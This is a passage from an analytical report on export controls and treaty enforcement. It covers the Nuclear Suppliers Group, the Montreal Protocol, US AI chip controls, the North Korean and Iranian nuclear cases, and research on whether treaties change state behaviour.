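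American officials decided that a stricter system would fail without France. One of them was Fred Iklé, who had written about deterring treaty violations in 1960 and now ran the US arms control agency. French diplomats worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves". Kissinger won them over by promising that the exporters would decide everything by consensus. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. Because they had to agree unanimously, their guidelines asked for no more than the most reluctant member would accept. The group did not require buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. That year it also added a list of dual-use goods, such as certain pumps and lasers.

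The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) now has 48 member governments. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, explains that the group never approves or blocks a sale itself. If a German company receives an order for pumps from a foreign trading firm, for example, it applies to the German government for a licence. Officials check whether the pumps are on the group's list, whether they suit the stated use and whether the buyer has a history of secret purchases. They can also refuse unlisted goods if they suspect a weapons programme. When they refuse, they notify the other members, and a government that later receives the same request should consult them before deciding.

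These notices matter because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. If ten suppliers each recognise a disguised order nine times out of ten, a buyer who approaches all ten has a 65 per cent chance that at least one will sell. Reitmann reports that members now share less of this information as relations between them worsen. They have also failed to agree to share it with the IAEA, which could use it to look for secret programmes.

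The NSG has no power to verify that its members follow the guidelines or to penalise those that do not. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India although 32 of the 34 members had said this would contradict Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. When China joined in 2004, it declared that two reactors for Pakistan fell under an exception for older contracts. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that China announced two more in 2010 on the same grounds.

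In 2008, under American pressure, the members also jointly exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and admit inspectors to the civilian ones. The exemption allowed India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, to buy nuclear goods without giving up its weapons.

Even a united group can only delay a determined government. George Vest, an American official who helped found the NSG, wrote at the time that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. Pakistan, the target of much of the early effort, tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

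### Chemicals, arms and a growing resentment

Exporters later formed similar groups for other goods. Australia convened the first meeting of the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The group has grown from 15 countries to 42 plus the European Union, according to *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (Wong, 2025). Members keep common lists of chemicals, germs and equipment, but the Australia Group (2026) stresses that each has "sovereign control" over licences and judges the risks for itself. Some non-members also use the lists, and Albania and Montenegro formally pledged to follow them in 2025.

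The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use technology. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War body through which Western countries kept advanced goods from the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's members cannot veto each other's sales, as COCOM's could, but any member, including Russia, can veto additions to its control list. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russian vetoes in 2025 led a growing number of states to adopt the blocked controls on their own. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). China makes many of the same technologies but is outside the arrangement, and a diplomat told The Star that China had never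 applied to join (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026).

Many countries outside these groups regard them as a way for rich states to protect their lead. China has raised this complaint at the UN General Assembly, which passed Chinese resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 expressing concern that export controls infringe on peaceful uses of technology. Huang reported that the first passed narrowly, with 55 countries against. New Zealand voted against the 2024 version, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade argues in *United Nations General Assembly* that the resolution would undermine the groups.

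The available figures suggest a small burden. Reitmann calculates that the European Union's controls cover 2 per cent of its exports and block 0.04 per cent. But such figures leave out customers who never ordered because they expected a refusal, and they have no bearing on the complaint that the sellers wrote the rules alone.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty open to every state, produced the most successful trade controls on a dangerous technology. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone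 over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989.

At first the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to stop increasing their use of halons, which are chemicals for fighting fires. It defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

so governments could calculate it from factory and customs records without counting refrigerators.

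The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the controlled substances from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later extended the import ban to products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. A non-party could be exempted from the bans by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

Suppose a country saves 4 by staying out of such a treaty and would lose 10 if the whole world stopped trading with it in these goods. If the members make up 30 per cent of the market, the country loses 3 and stays out. At 50 per cent it would lose 5, so it does better to join, and its joining increases the loss for countries still outside. To make sure the members would start with a large share, the drafters let the treaty take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986,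 had ratified it. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's wide membership.

The threat did not persuade China and India to join, because they had large home markets and argued that rich countries had caused the damage. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has spent more than $4 billion. Poorer countries also received about ten extra years to meet most deadlines.

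The parties could quickly tighten limits on chemicals already on the list by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By 1992 the parties had turned the original 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 1996 for industrial countries.

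A committee of ten parties deals with countries that miss their targets, and a country can report itself. The committee first asks what went wrong and helps draw up a plan with dates. If that fails, the full meeting of the parties can issue a warning or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade. In 1995, Russia announced that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The parties restricted its exports while foreign donors paid to close its factories, and Russia ended production in 2000.

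Every UN member has joined the protocol. A UN-sponsored scientific assessment found in 2022 that the parties had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

#### The missing CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that someone was probably again making CFC-11, a gas once common in foam. Countries had declared almost no production since 2010, yet annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012.

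A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol then compared measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. In 2019 the team traced about 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, roughly half the increase, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it because it was cheaper. Chinese officials disputed the scale but raided factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their earlier level, without any trade penalty.

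The protocol has no inspectors of its own and relies on national reports, which had missed the problem. Scientists detected it because CFC-11 spreads through the air and has no natural source. They still took about five years to notice, and they could not locate the rest of the increase because few monitoring stations cover other parts of the world.

#### Substitutes and few producers

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. Governments therefore had few factories to regulate. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont and its competitors could sell newer chemicals instead, often at higher prices, and a worldwide ban protected their investment in these substitutes from cheaper CFCs. The main substitutes also had faults, and in 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut one group,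 the hydrofluorocarbons, because they warm the climate.

Consumers gave up very little under the Montreal Protocol, since they could still buy refrigerators. This is the main reason to be cautious about applying its model to AI. Advanced chips come from few producers, as CFCs did in the 1980s, but a government that gives up a powerful AI system has no harmless substitute for it. It would also gain far more from cheating than a foam maker gains from using banned CFCs.

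### American controls on AI chips

The United States uses the concentration of chip production to limit China's access to computing power. It imposed these controls on its own rather than through a treaty, so it can change them at any time. China never agreed to them, so it breaks no promise by working around them.

American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the companies that control the main steps in making these chips.

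| Step | Companies | Based in |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC, almost all | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States |
| Packaging that joins processor and memory | TSMC, most | Taiwan |

American law also covers foreign products made with American technology, including practically every advanced chip. The same concentration in the chip supply chain could help an AI treaty's inspectors track new chips, or let its members cut off supplies to a violator.

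In October 2022 the US government blocked sales of high-end AI chips to China and restricted the equipment and software for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this a landmark in relations between the two countries. The rule depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later the US restricted those versions too and extended its controls to two older generations of ASML's chipmaking machines. In December 2024 it added 140 companies to its trade blacklist and exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls (CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*).

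Policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, case by case instead of with a presumption of refusal. On 31 May it reminded exporters that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had required licences since 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Chinese companies had already obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

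Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls "a path of least resistance". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world to have a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already providing such computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies operating there.

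According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of similar speed. That would have taken about eight weeks, and the same work would take about five months on 760 chips. A company could therefore stay under the threshold and still train such a model, but more slowly. It might also rent more chips from data centres with no links to each other.

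### What the chip controls have achieved

The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that attributes about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China, less than 6 per cent. The true share could be higher, because the owners of many chips are unknown and the count does not show who rents them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

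The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from making fairly advanced chips or training strong models. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond the 14- to 16-nanometre level at which Washington had hoped to hold China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that American officials underestimated how far companies could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. The controls also give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which may weaken American leverage over time.

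China regards the controls as an attempt to hold back its development, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" system of export controls. China has also imposed export controls of its own, since it dominates the supply of several minerals that the electronics industry needs. After the United States updated its controls in December 2024, China restricted exports of critical minerals to US military users, and in October 2025 it announced worldwide controls on rare earths. The next month it agreed to suspend the rare earth controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes.

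A country could end the Montreal Protocol's trade bans against it by joining the treaty or keeping to its limits. The United States has not named any step that would end its chip controls on China. The controls therefore give China a reason to build its own chips without encouraging it to accept limits on AI. An AI treaty could offer chips to states that accept inspection, but China would want assurance that the United States could not withdraw the offer as easily as it has changed its chip controls.

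## What followed when violators were caught, 1993 to 2026

Export controls can slow a weapons programme, but other governments still have to decide how to respond when inspectors catch a state breaking a treaty. North Korea and Iran are the longest-running cases. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on each country's nuclear programme years after the breach was exposed, and by then North Korea had tested a bomb. North Korea now has dozens of nuclear weapons. Iran has no known weapons, but inspectors have lost track of enough uranium to make about ten.

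### North Korea and the refused inspection

North Korea (DPRK) joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union demanded it in return for power reactors. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. The agreement did not take effect until April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

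That May, North Korea declared a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, north of the capital. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Separated plutonium slowly produces another element, americium, so chemists can estimate when the separation took place. The IAEA's analysis pointed to several operations. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same batch. North Korea had evidently separated more than it declared, but the IAEA could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

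The answer probably lay in two buildings that North Korea had not declared. American satellite pictures suggested that the buildings stored nuclear waste, and someone had planted trees to disguise them. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, the agency's first attempt at one at an undeclared site. North Korea refused again and on 12 March gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April, less than a year after the first inspections, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

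The Council responded slowly and weakly. On 11 May it voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, but the suspect buildings stayed closed. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made. The Board cut off technical assistance, and North Korea quit the agency. On 16 June the United States proposed a series of increasingly severe UN sanctions. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war.

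### A freeze, a withdrawal and a bomb

Former President Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and its reprocessing plant and promised to dismantle them later. In return, the United States arranged for a consortium to build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, at a cost of about $4 billion, and to supply fuel oil until they were ready. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but they would not see the suspect buildings until much of the reactor project was complete, which would take at least five years.

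Fischer concludes that the United States accepted uncertainty about North Korea's existing plutonium in order to stop it from making more. Critics complained that Washington was rewarding a state for stopping what it had already promised not to do, and that other states would copy North Korea. But they had no credible alternative, and the freeze stopped work on reactors that were still unfinished. One of these, which North Korea never completed, could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

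The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a separate, secret programme to enrich uranium, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea lifted the freeze on 13 December, began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. The agency had held 17 rounds of technical talks since 1994 without making progress on the main questions about North Korea's original declaration.

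On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was lawful. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but China opposed sanctions and the Council took no action. Inspectors had been watching the fuel unloaded in 1994 until North Korea expelled them. North Korea separated plutonium from that fuel and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

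Five days later the Council imposed its first sanctions on the nuclear programme. It had banned missile-related trade that July, after a series of missile launches. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by September 2017, and the Council kept adding sanctions, eventually banning the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capping its oil imports. China and Russia voted for every one of these resolutions. The sanctions hurt North Korea's trade badly but did not stop its weapons programme. By 2025, it had about 50 warheads, according to outside estimates.

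From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Council on how North Korea evaded the sanctions, for example by transferring oil between ships at sea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended on 30 April. By then Russia was receiving North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, and the panel had begun to document this trade. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, which lacks the UN's authority.

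Russia was able to end the panel with one veto because the panel's mandate needed regular renewal. It could not end the sanctions this way, because they have no expiry date and the United States could veto any resolution to lift them. Treaty drafters can protect monitors from such a veto by giving them a permanent mandate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

### Iran from exposure to sanctions

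In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that under its safeguards arrangements it did not have to declare Natanz until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. That was a defensible reading of the rules. But in 2003 inspectors discovered that Iran had also concealed uranium imports and enrichment experiments, some dating from the 1980s, which its safeguards agreement plainly required it to report.

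The Board could have found Iran in breach that year. It held back because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which agreed to suspend enrichment. The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed processing uranium. The Board found Iran in breach in September and reported it to the Security Council the following February. In December 2006 the Council banned trade that could help Iran's nuclear and missile programmes.

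| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Mid-1992 | August 2002 |
| Finding of non-compliance | April 1993 | September 2005 |
| Report to the Security Council | April 1993 | February 2006 |
| First UN sanctions on the nuclear programme | October 2006 | December 2006 |
| From exposure to sanctions | About 170 months | 52 months |
| From finding to sanctions | 162 months | 15 months |

These delays were not entirely wasted, since North Korea had stopped making plutonium and Iran had stopped enriching uranium for part of the time. But a penalty was least likely when it could have done the most good. North Korea tested a bomb 45 months after expelling the inspectors, and the Council imposed no nuclear sanctions in that time. In terms of Iklé's argument about deterrence, violations in both countries were likely to be detected but unlikely to draw a prompt response.

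The UN sanctions on Iran grew stricter until 2010, and in 2012 the United States and the European Union did much more damage by targeting Iran's oil sales and banks. Iran still increased its centrifuges from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. By then each side had something valuable to trade, and in July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and admit inspectors under the Additional Protocol. In return, the UN, the United States and the European Union lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

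American officials estimated that under the limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. That would give other governments time to notice a breach and respond, provided they did not spend another 52 months arguing.

### How snapback gets round the veto

Western governments feared that if Iran cheated after the sanctions ended, Russia or China would veto new ones. The negotiators therefore agreed on a "snapback" procedure that a veto could not block. A party that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal would first take its complaint to a commission of the parties, a process lasting about five weeks. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, all the earlier UN sanctions returned automatically.

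Any permanent member, including the one that made the complaint, could veto such a resolution, so Britain or France, for example, could restore the sanctions even if the other 14 members of the Council objected. This gave the accuser an advantage that the veto normally gives to the accused state's friends.

The procedure had several limits. It could restore only sanctions that the Council had already passed, so it would have been no use against a first offender. Russia and China had to agree to it in advance, which they did in 2015 as part of a bargain they wanted. It would lapse after ten years, on 18 October 2025. A party also could not restore only some of the sanctions in response to a small breach, and Iran had warned that it would stop complying with the deal if any of them returned.

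The deal's designers had prepared mainly for an Iranian violation, but the United States was the first to abandon it. President Donald Trump pulled out in May 2018, complaining that the limits would expire too soon and did not cover missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran had no equivalent of snapback to use against the United States. It waited a year, then began exceeding the limits in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the 3.67 per cent the deal allowed.

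In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, most of them because Washington had left the deal, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany could still use snapback but hoped to revive the deal, so they waited until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned eight days later, though Russia and China declared their return void.

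The European governments hesitated for six years before triggering snapback, which then restored sanctions within 30 days. The mechanism kept a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make governments willing to act or make Russia and China apply sanctions they considered unlawful.

### Bombed sites and missing uranium

By the time the sanctions returned, Israel and the United States had used force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, mainly because Iran had not explained uranium traces at several undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day and the United States joined on 22 June, both without Security Council authorisation. Israel had prepared for such an attack long before the vote, so the finding at most gave it a convenient time to act.

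*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. No sanction had set the programme back so far or so fast. But Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA had last put that stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (0.6 × 440.9). The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 25 kg, so this is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further and can build the rest of the weapon. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should check such material every month. By November 2026, they had been unable to do so for 17 months.

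The attack also prevented the IAEA from inspecting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency now says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Like the first, it included attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council again. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council in October that Iran had a "legal obligation" to grant access. But the only inspections he reported in November, for the latest quarter, were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

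Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but not while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that Iran was "stonewalling" and that no technical obstacle prevented a visit.

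Both positions have some merit. Iran is still a party to the NPT, which makes no exception for a state under threat. But if an inspector found the missing uranium and its location leaked, Iran's enemies would know where to strike. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential findings. This danger is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, and after two rounds of bombing it is much harder to dismiss Iran's concern as an excuse.

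Military force therefore delayed Iran's nuclear program but left outsiders knowing less about it. Whether the delay was worth that loss depends largely on what has happened to the uranium, which nobody outside Iran can currently establish.

### Are most violations deliberate?

North Korea and Iran are extreme cases. Some other breaches found by the IAEA's Board were much easier to resolve. Romania's new government reported the country's past breach after the fall of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Looking at a wider range of treaties might suggest that enforcement matters less than the long crises over North Korea and Iran imply.

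In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known case for this view, arguing that governments usually keep their treaties and only rarely commit "a willful flouting of legal obligation". Officials find it easier to follow an established rule than to keep reassessing whether to follow it. States also help to write their treaties and can refuse to join, so the rules tend to suit them. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody could prove a general tendency to comply, but they adopted it as a working assumption because it directed attention to remedies other than sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective.

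"On Compliance" (1993) traced most apparent violations to three causes. The first is unclear wording. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, but the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 km inside its border, and nobody could say for certain whether that counted. The second is weak capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC use, and most of the rest were poor countries that lacked the necessary experts. The third is that large economic changes take time, so a country may miss a target while honestly working towards it.

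If they are right, clearer rules, technical help and patient discussion should solve most problems. Their best example is oil tankers, which used to wash out their tanks at sea. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but nobody could check what captains did in mid-ocean, and tighter limits achieved little. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that oil and water never mixed. The tanks cost more, but port officials could easily see whether a ship had them, and nearly every new ship complied.

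Chayes and Chayes also cited North Korea as a state that had submitted to inspection under pressure. Their article appeared in spring 1993, just as North Korea was refusing the special inspection and announcing its withdrawal. Their argument allowed for some deliberate violations, so the mistake does not refute it, but it shows that a government's formal acceptance of inspectors can be very misleading.

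Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, offered a different explanation of the good record. Governments that cannot enforce a demanding treaty may sign an easy one and then keep it. The paper compared two school orchestras that both make few mistakes in concerts, although one has cut its rehearsals by three-quarters. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

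Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms agreements were shallow by this standard. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let each superpower's stock of long-range nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

They illustrated the link between depth and enforcement with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. A country that cheats gains for one period, after which the other punishes it by raising its own tariffs. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even a permanent return to high tariffs could not deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend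 on the assumptions, but the pattern should hold whenever each side would like to cheat while the other complies.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made real cuts in planned fleets but had no system of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman consider its limits workable because spies could count the ships, though they could not easily weigh them. Downs and colleagues list Japanese and Italian cruisers about 20 per cent heavier than their governments announced, and two American aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons each, 3,000 over the treaty's limit. The American case is less clear because the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against bombs and torpedoes, the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes describe.

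Trade law gives them a better example. As governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also made the rules easier to enforce. Until 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Under the new World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. This reversed the default in much the same way as snapback later did. But in 2017 the United States began blocking the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new cases, so a losing country could stall a ruling by appealing.

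The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut long-range ones are a problem for this theory, because they were deep and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet Union was changing so much by then that it might have made large cuts anyway. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if its defenders can reclassify deep treaties as shallow once states comply with them.

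The two views also apply to different kinds of violator. Russia stopped making CFCs once foreign donors paid to close its factories. North Korea already knew that it had to declare its plutonium. A single treaty's depth can also vary from one party to another. The NPT required almost no change from a country that had no interest in nuclear weapons and a great deal from North Korea, so high average compliance is little evidence of how well the treaty restrains the few states that want to break it.

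### Measuring the effect of a treaty

Researchers have tried to settle the argument with statistics. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But most members might never have wanted nuclear weapons. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less nuclear proliferation among the treaty's members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

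Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 countries want the bomb, each of the 20 has a 20 per cent chance of starting a programme in a given year, and a treaty changes nobody's behaviour. Fifteen of the 20 stay out of the treaty, along with 25 peaceful countries. The other five join, along with 55 peaceful countries. In an average year, three of the 40 countries outside the treaty start a programme, or 7.5 per cent, compared with one of the 60 inside, or 1.7 per cent. The treaty appears to cut the risk by more than three-quarters, although it has no effect.

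Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this distortion in 2016. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they used each country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT in each year. They then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In this matched sample, members had an estimated 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members.

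The matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has strong reasons to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be very influential to reverse their result, so some real effect is likely, but its size is uncertain. There have also been so few nuclear programmes that changing the start date of one or two can alter a study's findings.

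CSIS also describes countries whose leaders join a treaty willingly but whose later leaders wish they had not. Iran, for example, ratified the NPT in 1970 under the shah and had a revolution nine years later. The treaty gave inspectors rights that the new government might never have granted, and leaving would have signaled its intentions. A treaty can therefore be useful even if every state is sincere when it signs.

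*Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), part of a debate about monetary rules, argues that a simple comparison cannot measure the effect of treaties because states do not join them at random. This does not prove that treaties have no effect.

The Canadian legal scholar Steven Hoffman led the broadest attempt to find one, published in 2022. His team used a method from medical research, searching 11 databases and finding 224 statistical evaluations of treaties among 24,096 records, he wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, he told Nautilus, a science magazine. The team found that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, while treaties in other fields, including security, the environment and human rights, mostly did not.

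The team also compared how the treaties were designed. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within the drafters' control that seemed able to improve the less successful kinds of treaty, which supports Downs and colleagues. But the treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes, which is closer to the view of Chayes and Chayes.

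The synthesis has the same weaknesses as the studies it combines. If willing states join and reluctant ones stay out, the studies will overstate a treaty's effect. If a treaty also changes the behaviour of states that never joined, they will understate it, because members and non-members will look alike. Trade treaties also have an advantage that is hard for other treaties to copy, because an injured country can raise tariffs on the offender's goods. A country that discovers a neighbour's secret weapons programme has no response that takes as few resources or is as easy to adjust.

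*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to sort 128 arms agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by their type of oversight. Some gave an independent body the right to check compliance, some relied on each state's own reports, and some provided only for consultation. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

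That last figure may depend on how the researchers classified the agreements. A treaty signed in 2006 made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone and required its five members to accept IAEA inspections, including under the Additional Protocol. But the decline is real for the larger military powers, which have not created another inspectorate on the scale of the one for chemical weapons.

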